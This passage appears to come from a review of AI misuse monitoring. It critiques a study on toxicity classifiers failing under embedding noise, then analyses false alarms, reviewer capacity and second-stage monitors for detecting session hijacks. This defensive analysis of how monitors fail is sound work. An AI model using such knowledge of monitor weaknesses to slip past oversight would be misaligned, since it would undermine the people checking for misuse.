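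The most alarming result comes from *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), but it is less convincing. They imitated a model update by adding noise to embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents text. A toxicity classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, which shows that confidence is a poor warning sign. They describe the change as a rotation of about one degree, but by their own formula, random noise of that size in each of 896 dimensions would rotate an embedding by about 30 degrees. They also did not test a real update, so the study does not show that small updates make classifiers fail.

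### How many false alarms to accept

The case for accepting many false alarms is that the harm may be severe and checking an alert takes little time. In Abbasi and colleagues' test, the logistic regression would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions and catch 15 of the 20 hijacks. If each review took five minutes, reviewers would spend 17 hours, or just over an hour per hijack found. That time is well spent if a hijack could empty a bank account. At one hijack in 10,000 sessions, finding each one would take about 200 hours, which could still be worthwhile if it prevented a catastrophe.

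A second monitor can filter out many of the false alerts. Suppose it keeps 90% of the correct alerts and 5% of the false ones. Of the 203 alerts, 23 would remain, and 60% of them would be correct. But a 5% false-positive rate measured on ordinary sessions would not apply to these alerts, because many of the false ones come from harmless sessions that resemble misuse. If the second monitor kept 30% of the false alerts, 70 alerts would remain and only 20% would be correct.

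The main objection is that reviewers have limited time. If a team can review only 20 of the 203 alerts and picks them at random, it will find one or two of the 20 hijacks. With the neural network's 58 alerts, it would find four or five, even though that detector flags fewer hijacks in total. Once there are more alerts than the team can review, adding more can reduce the number of hijacks it finds.

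Reviewers may also start to dismiss alerts. If one alert in 2,500 is correct, evidence that makes a hijack 100 times as likely raises its probability to only about 4%. A reviewer who closes such alerts will nearly always be right, but will occasionally dismiss a real hijack.

False alarms also harm users, because a stranger may read their private work or the company may suspend their accounts. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a harmless user with 50 sessions a month has a 39% chance of triggering at least one false alert in that month, if the errors are independent. At 0.1%, the chance is 5%. In practice, the errors would fall mostly on people whose ordinary work resembles an attack, such as security researchers. At the logistic regression's 38.7% false-positive rate for look-alikes, such a person would trigger about 19 false alerts in 50 sessions. An alert may be enough evidence to justify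 a second check but far too little to justify suspending an account.
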